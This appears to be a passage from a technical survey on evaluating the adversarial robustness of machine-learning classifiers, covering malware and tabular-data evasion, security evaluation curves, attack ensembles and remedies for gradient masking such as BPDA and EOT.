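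Evading Sec-SVM took more feature changes than evading plain DREBIN, and its designers had used the number of changes to measure its security. But the finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded DREBIN, and producing them still took little effort. Counting changed features had therefore overstated the benefit of the defence. Sec-SVM also detected less malware before any attack, catching 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while DREBIN caught 5,330.

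Knowing what kinds of changes attackers can make to an object may help a defender more than a limit on the number of changes. For example, if a malware detector scores apps by a weighted sum of their features and no weight is negative, adding code can never lower an app's score. *More Is Never Less* (2026) applies this idea, with a more elaborate model, to defend Android malware detectors against attackers who only add to apps.

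### Windows programs and secml-malware

Windows programs have a strict file layout, so an attack that alters their bytes as if they were pixels usually produces a file that does not run. *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021) presents a Python library that builds attacks from manipulations chosen to keep the program working. The library offers white-box and black-box attacks and comes from the same research group as the general-purpose library secml. It gives the evaluator an altered program she can run, rather than just the altered list of numbers that a general-purpose attack would produce.

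*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study that uses the library, also records which attacks need a further check in a sandbox (an isolated machine for running malware safely). The command-line tool ToucanStrike lets people run the attacks without writing code.

In a realistic test, the altered program must still work, and the alteration must survive any preprocessing. The simplest manipulation is to append bytes to the end of a file, where the program never reads them. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an earlier attack of this kind would fail if preprocessing removed the redundant bytes. An evaluator who tests the classifier alone won't notice this, so she has to find out what the deployed system does to a file before classifying it.

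### Loans, phishing pages and network traffic

Tabular data, which come in rows and columns like a spreadsheet, have constraints of their own. A web address can't be shorter than the host name inside it. An applicant for a loan can change the amount she asks for, but not the figures that the lender computes about her. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, assembled five datasets with such rules written out:

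| Task | Features | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |
| Credit scoring | 28 | 9 |
| Detecting Windows malware | 24,222 | 7 |
| Detecting phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| Predicting survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 |

They trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset, with and without adversarial training and with several ways of generating extra training data, and evaluated more than 200 models. Their attack combines a gradient search that penalises broken constraints with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidate rows. By default, the attack could move a row by an l2 distance of at most 0.5. A row that broke a constraint counted as a failed attack.

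Networks that looked interchangeable on ordinary test data differed enormously under attack. These are the results, in per cent, for ordinary training without extra data:

| Network | Botnet: accuracy | Botnet: robust accuracy | Phishing: accuracy | Phishing: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 8.9 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 92.5 | 49.5 |
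| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 58.0 |
| TabNet | 96.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 11.0 |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the phishing task to between 56.2% and 91.8%. On the malware task, every network kept a robust accuracy of at least 92% with or without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust, which is too strong because the attack may have missed valid changes that would fool them. They also describe this dataset as the hardest of the five to attack, since each constraint involves most of its 24,222 features.

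The l2 budget is also hard to justify for tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the distances proposed for such data against human judgement, and say they chose l2 because it is well established.

In a smaller study, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) show the effect of leaving out the constraints. They used AURORA, their open-source evaluation tool, to test one network traffic classifier built with the decision-tree method CatBoost. The classifier used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test records correctly.

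HopSkipJump, a black-box attack developed for images, changed the classifier's answer on 81.8% of the records, but most of the altered records were invalid. For example, the connection state is a set of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which should be 1, and the attack put values as high as 247,739 in them. Silva and colleagues then repaired the records by rounding the numbers and keeping one state and one protocol per record, and the rate fell to 42.9%. A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data, reached 89.2% with records that passed the validity checks.

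AURORA multiplies an attack's success rate by a weight that shrinks as the attack's typical distance from the original data grows. For HopSkipJump, the weight was about 1/700, which reduced the rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The lower figure is therefore a discounted success rate, not the share of records that were valid.

AURORA also gives an overall robustness score out of 100. Judged by the strongest attacks, the classifier scored 73 ("robust") when the attacks ignored the constraints and 13 ("not robust") when they respected them. Even the 73 is a rather odd mixture, because it averages three measures of damage and AURORA discounts only two of them for invalid records. It counts those records in full in the third, the loss of accuracy.

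Ignoring constraints can bias a result in either direction, depending on how the evaluator counts impossible records. Counting them as successful attacks makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Discarding or discounting them makes it look stronger than it is, because the attack produced records that could never occur and missed valid ones that would have worked.

Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work, so their validity checks would accept a record that combined the protocol UDP with a connection reset, which only TCP has. The 89.2% may therefore include traffic that no attacker could send.

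### How often researchers leave the attacker out

Many papers on machine learning for security do not properly test attacks on the learned model. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Two reviewers read each paper, a third helped settle disagreements, and doubtful cases were decided in the paper's favour. One of the errors was an inappropriate threat model, defined as failing to consider attacks such as evasion and poisoning. It was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a shorter version of the study, reports that it was fully present in five papers (17%).

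Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers as representative examples, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. They also measure how often researchers neglected attackers, and provide little information about whether the attackers that researchers did test were realistic. The resulting advice is to assume an attacker who adapts to the system and to use white-box attacks where possible.

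One of their experiments shows how easily such neglect can matter. They trained DREBIN on legitimate apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address "play.google.com" became one of the five strongest signs that an app was legitimate, though an attacker could presumably add it to any app. Even without an attack, the share of malware that DREBIN caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play.

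### The case against small budgets and gradients

Critics of standard evaluations object both to the small budgets and to the assumption that attackers use gradients. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the first objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, since their viewers won't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

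Even when an attacker needs to go unnoticed, l2 and related distances (the l_p norms) are poor measures of what people see. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to spot, but usually counts as a large change by these measures. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to a few changes in the defender's feature space, and the Sec-SVM result supports their view.

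Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected evidence about what attackers do. They found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

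Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winner the last. Attack papers usually count queries, which doesn't measure the human effort of preparing an attack. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

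This evidence could miss the most successful attacks. The company's sample contained pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would not have included a page that fooled the detector with high confidence, which is what a capable gradient attacker would aim for. Incident databases likewise contain only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

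Later papers disagree about whether tested attacks resemble real ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and the features constrain one another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some would not have served a real attacker's goals. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) does use gradients, and assumes that an attacker without them would search in much the same way, by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, a patient attacker could also find the weaknesses that gradients reveal, and using gradients only helps the evaluator find them faster. This assumption is plausible, but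 the paper does not test it.

### Does failing the simple test mean failing the realistic one?

Carlini and colleagues concede that small l_p budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but defend their use because the budgets are precise enough to support well-defined measurements. They also think a classifier that fails such a test would "almost certainly" fail against a realistic attacker, although passing doesn't show that it would withstand one.

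The second argument works if the realistic attacker can do everything that the l_p attacker can. Someone who uploads an image file can, since she can set every pixel as she likes. It is less clear that someone who puts stickers on a stop sign can, because she does not directly control the pixels that a car's camera records.

The argument can fail for malware. If the Android detector from the example had no features with negative weights, an attacker who may change any two features could delete "sends text messages" and "reads contacts", lowering the score from 2.5 to −0.5. The detector would fail the small-budget test, but an attacker who can only add code could never get this app past it, however much she added. *Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point about malware in general, that a given program may have no working variant that evades a given detector. Carlini and colleagues note that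 small changes may not be what matters for malware, so their claim is best read as one about images.

The results for tabular data are mixed. Silva and colleagues' classifier failed both kinds of test, so a reader who saw only the unconstrained result of 81.8% would have reached the right conclusion, even though most of the records behind it were impossible. Simonetto and colleagues tested many more models and found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones under ordinary training. They did find a relation for three of the five kinds of network when they combined adversarial training with extra data. Failing an unconstrained test is therefore poor evidence that an ordinarily trained tabular model would fail a realistic one.

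Tests on features are still useful in these domains. Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem shows that if no feature change within Ω fools the classifier, no real object can fool it either. This requires Ω to include every change a real attacker could make, so the evaluator cannot restrict it to small changes for convenience. She must also prove that no change within Ω fools the classifier, which is easy for a weighted sum without negative weights but hard for a deep network.

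After a feature attack succeeds, the evaluator still has to build a real object with the altered features. The ELSA-RAMD benchmark for Android malware detectors, described in *DeepTrust* (2025), therefore has separate tracks for attacks that alter feature vectors and attacks that alter the apps themselves.

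## Measuring accuracy as the attack grows stronger

Testing the eight spam filters at a single attack strength would have missed either the differences between them or the fact that they all eventually failed. Evaluators therefore repeat the measurement at increasing strengths and plot the results in what Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. For evasion attacks on images, the horizontal axis is normally the perturbation budget and the vertical axis is robust accuracy. For poisoning, the horizontal axis can be the number of malicious samples in the training data.

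Göpfert (2019) proposed much the same plot in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* so that an analysis would not depend on one chosen budget. Robustness curves plot the error rate, so they rise where a security evaluation curve falls.

### Ten distances make a curve

Suppose an evaluator runs a minimum-norm attack on ten images and records the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on each. In units of 1/255, which is one level of colour value, the distances are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12. The first distance is 0 because the classifier gets that image wrong without any attack. Counting the images whose distance is greater than each budget gives the robust accuracy:

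| Budget (1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

One run per image has produced the whole curve, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances and count.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead, and they define it in two ways. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides the number of images with a distance of at most ε by the number of all images. By this definition, the success rate is 60% at a budget of 4, and robust accuracy is 1 minus the success rate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. Nine images qualify, and five of them fail at a budget of 4, so the rate is 56%. The gap between the two rates grows as clean accuracy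 (accuracy on unaltered inputs) falls. One of Jung and Szyller's networks had a clean accuracy of 84.2% and a robust accuracy of 49.4%, so its success rate is 50.6% by the first definition and 41.3% by the second.

The area under the whole curve equals the mean distance. Each image contributes a strip one tenth high and as long as its distance, so the total area in the example is a tenth of 43, or 4.3. Cinà and colleagues use this area to score attacks. The median distance is the budget at which half the images are misclassified, which is between 3 and 4 here.

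The mean is sensitive to a few very robust images. If the last distance were 112 instead of 12, the mean would rise to 14.3, although the curve would be the same at every budget below 12. An evaluator who considers changes above 8 irrelevant can measure the area under the curve only up to 8, which gives 3.9 in both cases.

### Curves from fixed-budget attacks

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD shows only whether it succeeded at the budget it was given. To draw a curve, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over budgets for each input, which takes fewer runs than trying every budget. For example, if the smallest change that fools the classifier on an image is 5/255, the evaluator might search budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, then succeeds at 6/255 and 5/255, so the search takes four runs instead of sixteen.

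The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is not always true in practice. If PGD failed at 8, the search would move to larger budgets and record a distance greater than 8. The resulting curve would be too high, but it would still be an upper bound on the true curve.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Comparing classifiers at a single budget can be misleading, as A and B from the first section show. B is more robust than A at a budget of 0.05, but at 0.2 B fails on all four of its inputs and A on only two. Someone could therefore make either classifier look better by choosing the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove more generally that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are two classifiers such that one is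 more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

The same happens with trained networks. Risse and colleagues ran PGD against five small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. Converted from error rates, the robust accuracies in per cent were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
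| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training with a robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several distances | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Of the four defences, adversarial training ranked first at the smallest budget and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the normal range for CIFAR-10 papers. But of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, and five more for only a few.

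Developers can also tune a defence to the budget they expect others to use in testing. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for two networks trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar collection of clothing images. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1, which could mean that training had moved the decision boundary just past that distance and done little beyond it. A result at 0.1 alone would not show whether protection drops at larger distances.

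Changing the distance measure can also change how classifiers rank, even linear ones. An attacker could fool the linear classifier in the first section with an l2 change of 0.063 or an l-infinity change of 0.05. If another linear classifier has weights (3.5, 0) and gives the input the same score of 0.2, the attacker needs a change of 0.057 under either measure. The first classifier is harder to fool under l2 but easier under l-infinity. Risse and colleagues show that switching between such distances only stretches a linear classifier's curve, but the curves of two classifiers may stretch by different amounts, so they can cross under one distance and not under the other.

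### Errors that the curve can expose

Robust accuracy should never rise with the budget, because an attacker who may make a large change may also make a small one. Carlini and colleagues treat any rise as a sign of a flawed attack. FGSM is prone to producing such rises because its single step always uses the full budget and can jump over the region where the classifier is wrong. The evaluator can correct the curve by counting an image misclassified at a small budget as misclassified at all larger ones, but she should also find out why the attack missed it at the larger budget. Checking for a rise is useful only when she runs the attack separately at each budget, because a curve computed from the smallest successful change found for each image cannot rise, however bad the attack was.

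The curve should also reach zero. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so the attack should always succeed. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has applied the attack incorrectly. They advise extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero. *AttackBench* adds that results at larger budgets help to distinguish an attack with a coding error from one that is merely weak against a particular model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted curves for eight CIFAR-10 models and found that iterative attacks reduced accuracy to zero as the budget grew.

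Some results are impossible even before that point. When pixels run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. A classifier that always gives this grey image the same label can be right for only one class, which is 10% of the images if there are ten equally common classes. A reported accuracy of 30% at this budget would therefore prove that the attack had missed some adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST under l2. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so the median size of the smallest change that fools a classifier cannot be above 9.

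A weak attack can pass all these checks. If an attack always found changes twice as large as necessary, the ten distances in the example would double. The curve would still fall steadily to zero, but it would show an accuracy of 60% instead of 40% at a budget of 4.

### The worst attack on each input

An evaluator can compensate for a weak attack by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each input. Suppose attack X succeeds only on the first half of a test set and attack Y only on the second half. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, so an evaluator who reports the lower of the two figures will report 50%. But an attacker can try both on every input, which reduces robust accuracy to 0%.

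Write c(x, a) = 1 if the classifier is still right on input x after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The two calculations are

lowest result of any one attack = min over a of [ mean over x of c(x, a) ]

result under the worst attack on each input = mean over x of [ min over a of c(x, a) ]

The second can never be higher than the first. Carlini and colleagues recommend the second, although they say the two are often very close in practice. It also prevents inconclusive reports in which defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y.

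To plot a curve, the evaluator uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each input. If a second attack lowered the ninth distance in the example from 8 to 3 but did worse on the other images, the combined list would use the 3 and keep the first attack's results for the rest, so the mean distance would fall from 4.3 to 3.8.

### Attack ensembles with a set number of queries

Running every available attack takes a lot of computation, and some attacks add almost nothing to the others. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues looked for small combinations of attacks that come close to the result of a whole pool. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attack methods, with variants that start from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. They tested 20 defences on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a much larger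 collection of photographs, with 1,000 images for each.

For each distance measure, a program built the combination step by step. At each step it gave more queries to the attack that would bring the combined curve closest to the whole pool's curve for each query added. It did this on 17 defences, stopping to save versions with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Scionis and colleagues then tried these on the other 13 defences and compared them with AutoAttack at the budgets for which AutoAttack results are normally reported. The results for 12,000 queries were:

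| Distance | Defences on which the new combination did at least as well | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack never needed more than 7,006 queries on these defences, so the largest combination had an advantage. Under l2, however, the 4,000-query version also did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 defences. The biggest gain under l2 was on an ImageNet defence whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest combination. Over whole curves, the new method did better on most defences under l-infinity as well, but that comparison is less exact because AutoAttack gives no distances. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten perturbation budgets and drew straight lines between the results.

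They also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at each of these budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places over the range. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of these moves may mean little, since a difference of a few correctly classified images can change a rank when the accuracies are close.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a defence's curve by the area for an imaginary defence that matches the best real one on every image. Each area is the mean size of the smallest change that fools the defence, so the index expresses a defence's mean as a share of the imaginary defence's mean. Giving all budgets equal weight is also a choice, and it includes some budgets that may be too large to matter. One CIFAR-10 defence came first on this index under l-infinity with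 87.7%, although two others had higher robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255. Its developers had trained it against l-infinity changes, and it ranked only 13th under l0, 14th under l1 and 16th under l2.

More queries can only lower a curve, so Scionis and colleagues reject a new defence without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. In their example, the new defence has a robust accuracy of 36.0% at 8/255, against 66.7% for the established one. The rule is sound as a comparison of measured curves, but it doesn't show that the new defence is less robust at every budget, as they claim. The established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it below the other. This risk is greatest for defences that mask their gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis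 and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot evaluate such defences faithfully.

### How many inputs to test

Robust accuracy on a test sample also differs by chance from robust accuracy on all the inputs the sample represents. If n randomly chosen inputs give a robust accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a robust accuracy of 48%, this gives:

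| Inputs tested | Margin of error | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 38% to 58% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 45% to 51% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 47% to 49% |

With ten inputs, as in the example, the margin around 40% would be about 30 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 100 inputs tested, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the attack could still succeed on up to about 3% of all inputs.

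The margin of error for a comparison of two classifiers depends on how often their results differ on the same inputs. If exactly one of them withstands the attack on 100 of 1,000 inputs, the margin on the difference between their accuracies is about 2 points. The three best CIFAR-10 defences in the *Adversarial Frontiers* tests had robust accuracies of 67.9%, 67.8% and 66.7% at 8/255, so 1,000 images may well be too few to rank them.

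Testing more inputs narrows the margin but does nothing about a weak attack.

### Clean accuracy and rejected inputs

The curve begins at clean accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to report. A defence that lowers clean accuracy can do more harm than good where attacks are rare. Suppose an undefended classifier is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of attacked ones, and a defended classifier is right on 84% and 50%. The undefended classifier makes fewer errors unless more than about 22% of inputs are attacked. If errors on attacked inputs do much more harm than other errors, the defence becomes worthwhile at a lower percentage.

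Some classifiers can refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious. If the evaluator counts every refusal as a successful defence, a classifier that refuses everything gets a perfect score. She therefore has to measure how many ordinary inputs it refuses as well. Both rates depend on a threshold, as in this invented example:

| Threshold | Ordinary inputs refused | Attacked inputs refused |
|---|---|---|
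| Lenient | 10% | 50% |
| Medium | 30% | 80% |
| Strict | 60% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The attacker has to both avoid refusal and cause a wrong answer, so the evaluator may need to run a new attack for each threshold.

An ROC curve describes one attack strength. To show several strengths in one plot, *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) sets each detector to flag 1% of legitimate samples and plots the share of malicious samples it catches as the attacker's budget grows. The paper does this for linear detectors of spam and malicious PDF files, and for handwritten digits. The attacker lowers each malicious sample's score as far as her budget allows. This is her best attack at any threshold, so these detectors need only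 one attack per budget.

Biggio and Roli report a curve for a classifier with a refusal option, part of a robot's vision system that recognises 28 kinds of object. The classifier refused images whose internal representation in the network was far from those of the training images. The refusal option helped only against small changes, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. After larger changes, the network represented the altered image just like a genuine image of the wrong class, so the classifier did not refuse it. Testing with only one small size of change would have made the refusal option look much more useful than it was.

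### Planting weak cases in the training data

Robust accuracy is an average over inputs, and Jung and Szyller argued in November 2026 that it hides the weakest cases. A robust accuracy of 90% at a given budget doesn't show how easily the remaining 10% fail. They propose deliberately creating weak cases by planting "canaries", training images with wrong labels. The idea comes from privacy research, where auditors insert unusual records to test how much a model reveals about its training data.

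First they train a reference network on the normal data. For each training image it gets right, they take the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit. They then estimate how low an attacker could push it:

estimated lowest margin = margin − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient)

The same calculation gave the exact result for the two-feature linear classifier, but for a deep network it gives only an estimate. Jung and Szyller relabel the images with the lowest estimates, giving each the class that came second, and train a new network with the defence they want to test. For each canary whose wrong label this network has learned, they use 20 steps of PGD to look for a change of at most 8/255 that restores the correct answer.

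In the main experiment they relabelled 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and tested three forms of adversarial training. The first is the method of Mądry and colleagues, and MART and TRADES are later variants. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Robust accuracy on the test set | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 51.3 | 36.8 | 67.4 | 91.1 |
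| MART | 52.7 | 35.5 | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| TRADES | 49.8 | 38.7 | 98.0 | 64.3 |

Jung and Szyller interpret the gap between 36.8% and 91.1% as evidence of failures that standard evaluation largely misses. They also tested two certified defences. Under randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to inputs and takes a vote among the resulting predictions, the average certified l2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance.

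The canary attack's success rate is less comparable with the ordinary attack's than it looks. The ordinary attack alters test images that the network classifies correctly so that it misclassifies them. The canary attack starts from training images that were chosen for being near the decision boundary and that the network already misclassifies, and alters them to restore the correct answer. A high success rate for the canary attack shows that these images are still close to the boundary, but not that an attacker could cause more errors than the robust accuracy suggests.

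An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin, and kept the ordinary image's original label. The network still assigned 119 of these 500 ordinary images to the second-placed class, and PGD restored the correct answer for 118 of them. The network learned the wrong label for 337 canaries, and PGD restored the correct answer for 307. The ordinary images also needed smaller changes, averaging 2.8/255 against 3.9/255 for the canaries. Relabelling therefore made the network wrong on more images but did not make the correct answers easier to restore. Jung and Szyller conclude that such weak cases already exist in the training data.

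An average can hide how easily some inputs fail, but an evaluator can find the weakest test inputs without retraining the model, because the distances used to plot a security evaluation curve already rank them. In the ten-image example, five newly broken images lower robust accuracy at 4/255 equally, but the list of distances shows that one of them needed a change of only 1/255.

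## Defences that mislead attacks, and attacks adapted to them

A security evaluation curve can fall smoothly to zero and still be much too high because the attack used was weak. Sometimes the defence itself weakens the attack. PGD uses the gradient to choose the direction of every step, so a defence that spoils the gradient stops PGD even if it removes no adversarial examples. Developers can cause this effect, called gradient masking, on purpose or by accident, as when they add a step to clean up the input. It can come from steps without a usable gradient, numbers too extreme for the computer to store, randomness, or very long chains of computation.

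### Rounding and other steps without a usable gradient

Suppose a defence tries to erase small adversarial changes by rounding every pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1 before classifying the image. The rounded value is a staircase function of the original value, with zero slope except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined. The gradient of the whole system is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But a change that moves a pixel past a jump still alters the classifier's input.

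Athalye and colleagues introduced a remedy called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through each step to get the output, and the backward pass goes through the steps in reverse, multiplying their slopes. BPDA keeps the real step in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it uses the slope of a smooth stand-in. Since a rounded pixel is close to the original, the stand-in for rounding can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. With g for the rounding and f for the loss computed from the rounded image, this gives

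gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x)

The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies the resulting step to the unrounded one.

As an example, put the rounding in front of the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, −1) and a bias of −0.5. The input is (0.42, 0.48), the budget 0.1 and the step size 0.04. Ordinary PGD never moves. With BPDA the gradient is (3, −1), and the attack succeeds after two steps:

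| Steps | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.42, 0.48) | (0.400, 0.467) | 0.233 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.52) | (0.400, 0.533) | 0.167 |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.56) | (0.333, 0.533) | −0.033 |
| 3 | (0.32, 0.58) | (0.333, 0.600) | −0.100 |

The first step doesn't change the rounded value of the first feature. The second step moves that feature past a jump, and the classifier misclassifies the input.

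An attacker who also used the stand-in for the forward pass would be attacking a classifier without the defence. Athalye and colleagues found this approach completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual.

One defence they broke this way was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of yes-or-no entries. With ten entries, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, using an attack they had designed for the encoding. BPDA, using entries that rise gradually as the stand-in, reduced the figure to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the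 network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained only against the developers' weaker attack.

### Saturated numbers and changed losses

A gradient can also vanish because computers store numbers with limited precision. Attacks often use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the true class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. With two classes, if the true class's logit is 2 higher than the other's, its probability is 0.88 and the gradient is −0.12. If it is 200 higher, the other class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The true class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient is 0. Defensive distillation stopped attacks in this way by inflating the logits.

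The remedy is to use a different loss, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Its slope is 1 in the first logit and −1 in the second, however large they are. However, one of the two terms can dominate and move the attack in a poor direction, a weakness that Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, calls imbalanced gradients. Talluri mentions an attack that separates the terms and did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

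A loss that rewards any wrong answer may also be unsuitable for attacking a detector. One method that Athalye and colleagues examined was a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, based on the distances from an input to its neighbours. Other researchers had proposed it for recognising adversarial examples, though they stressed that they did not intend it as a defence. It failed to recognise adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, even when the attacker had computed them without knowing about the detector.

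### Random defences

Some defences randomly alter the input or the network each time they run. The gradient then depends on the random draw, and a single draw can mislead the attack. Suppose four draws are equally likely, and the slope of the attack loss with respect to one pixel is −1 for three of them and +5 for the fourth. The average slope is 0.5, so the attacker should make the pixel darker to lower the expected loss. But l-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw per step it would make the pixel brighter three times out of four.

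Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws before each step:

gradient of the expected loss ≈ (1/k) × [∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₖ(x))]

Here t₁ to tₖ are k random transformations that the defence might apply. In the example, the step goes in the right direction 25% of the time with one draw, 76% with ten and 90% with 40. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the transformations, but not which one the defence will draw when it classifies her image.

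Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network. Its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten random draws and reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They also had to repair a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode.

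Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its developers tested it with an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings and paddings, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

An evaluator of a random defence also has to decide what counts as a successful attack, since the classifier may be right about an image on one draw and wrong on the next. Athalye and colleagues tried counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Even under this rule, the resizing defence had 0% accuracy and activation pruning had less than 10%.

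### Very long computations

Purification defences try to restore an image before classifying it, often by running a network many times and feeding each output back in. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of all these steps. Over 100 steps, a slope of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, and a slope of 1.1 enlarges it nearly 14,000 times.

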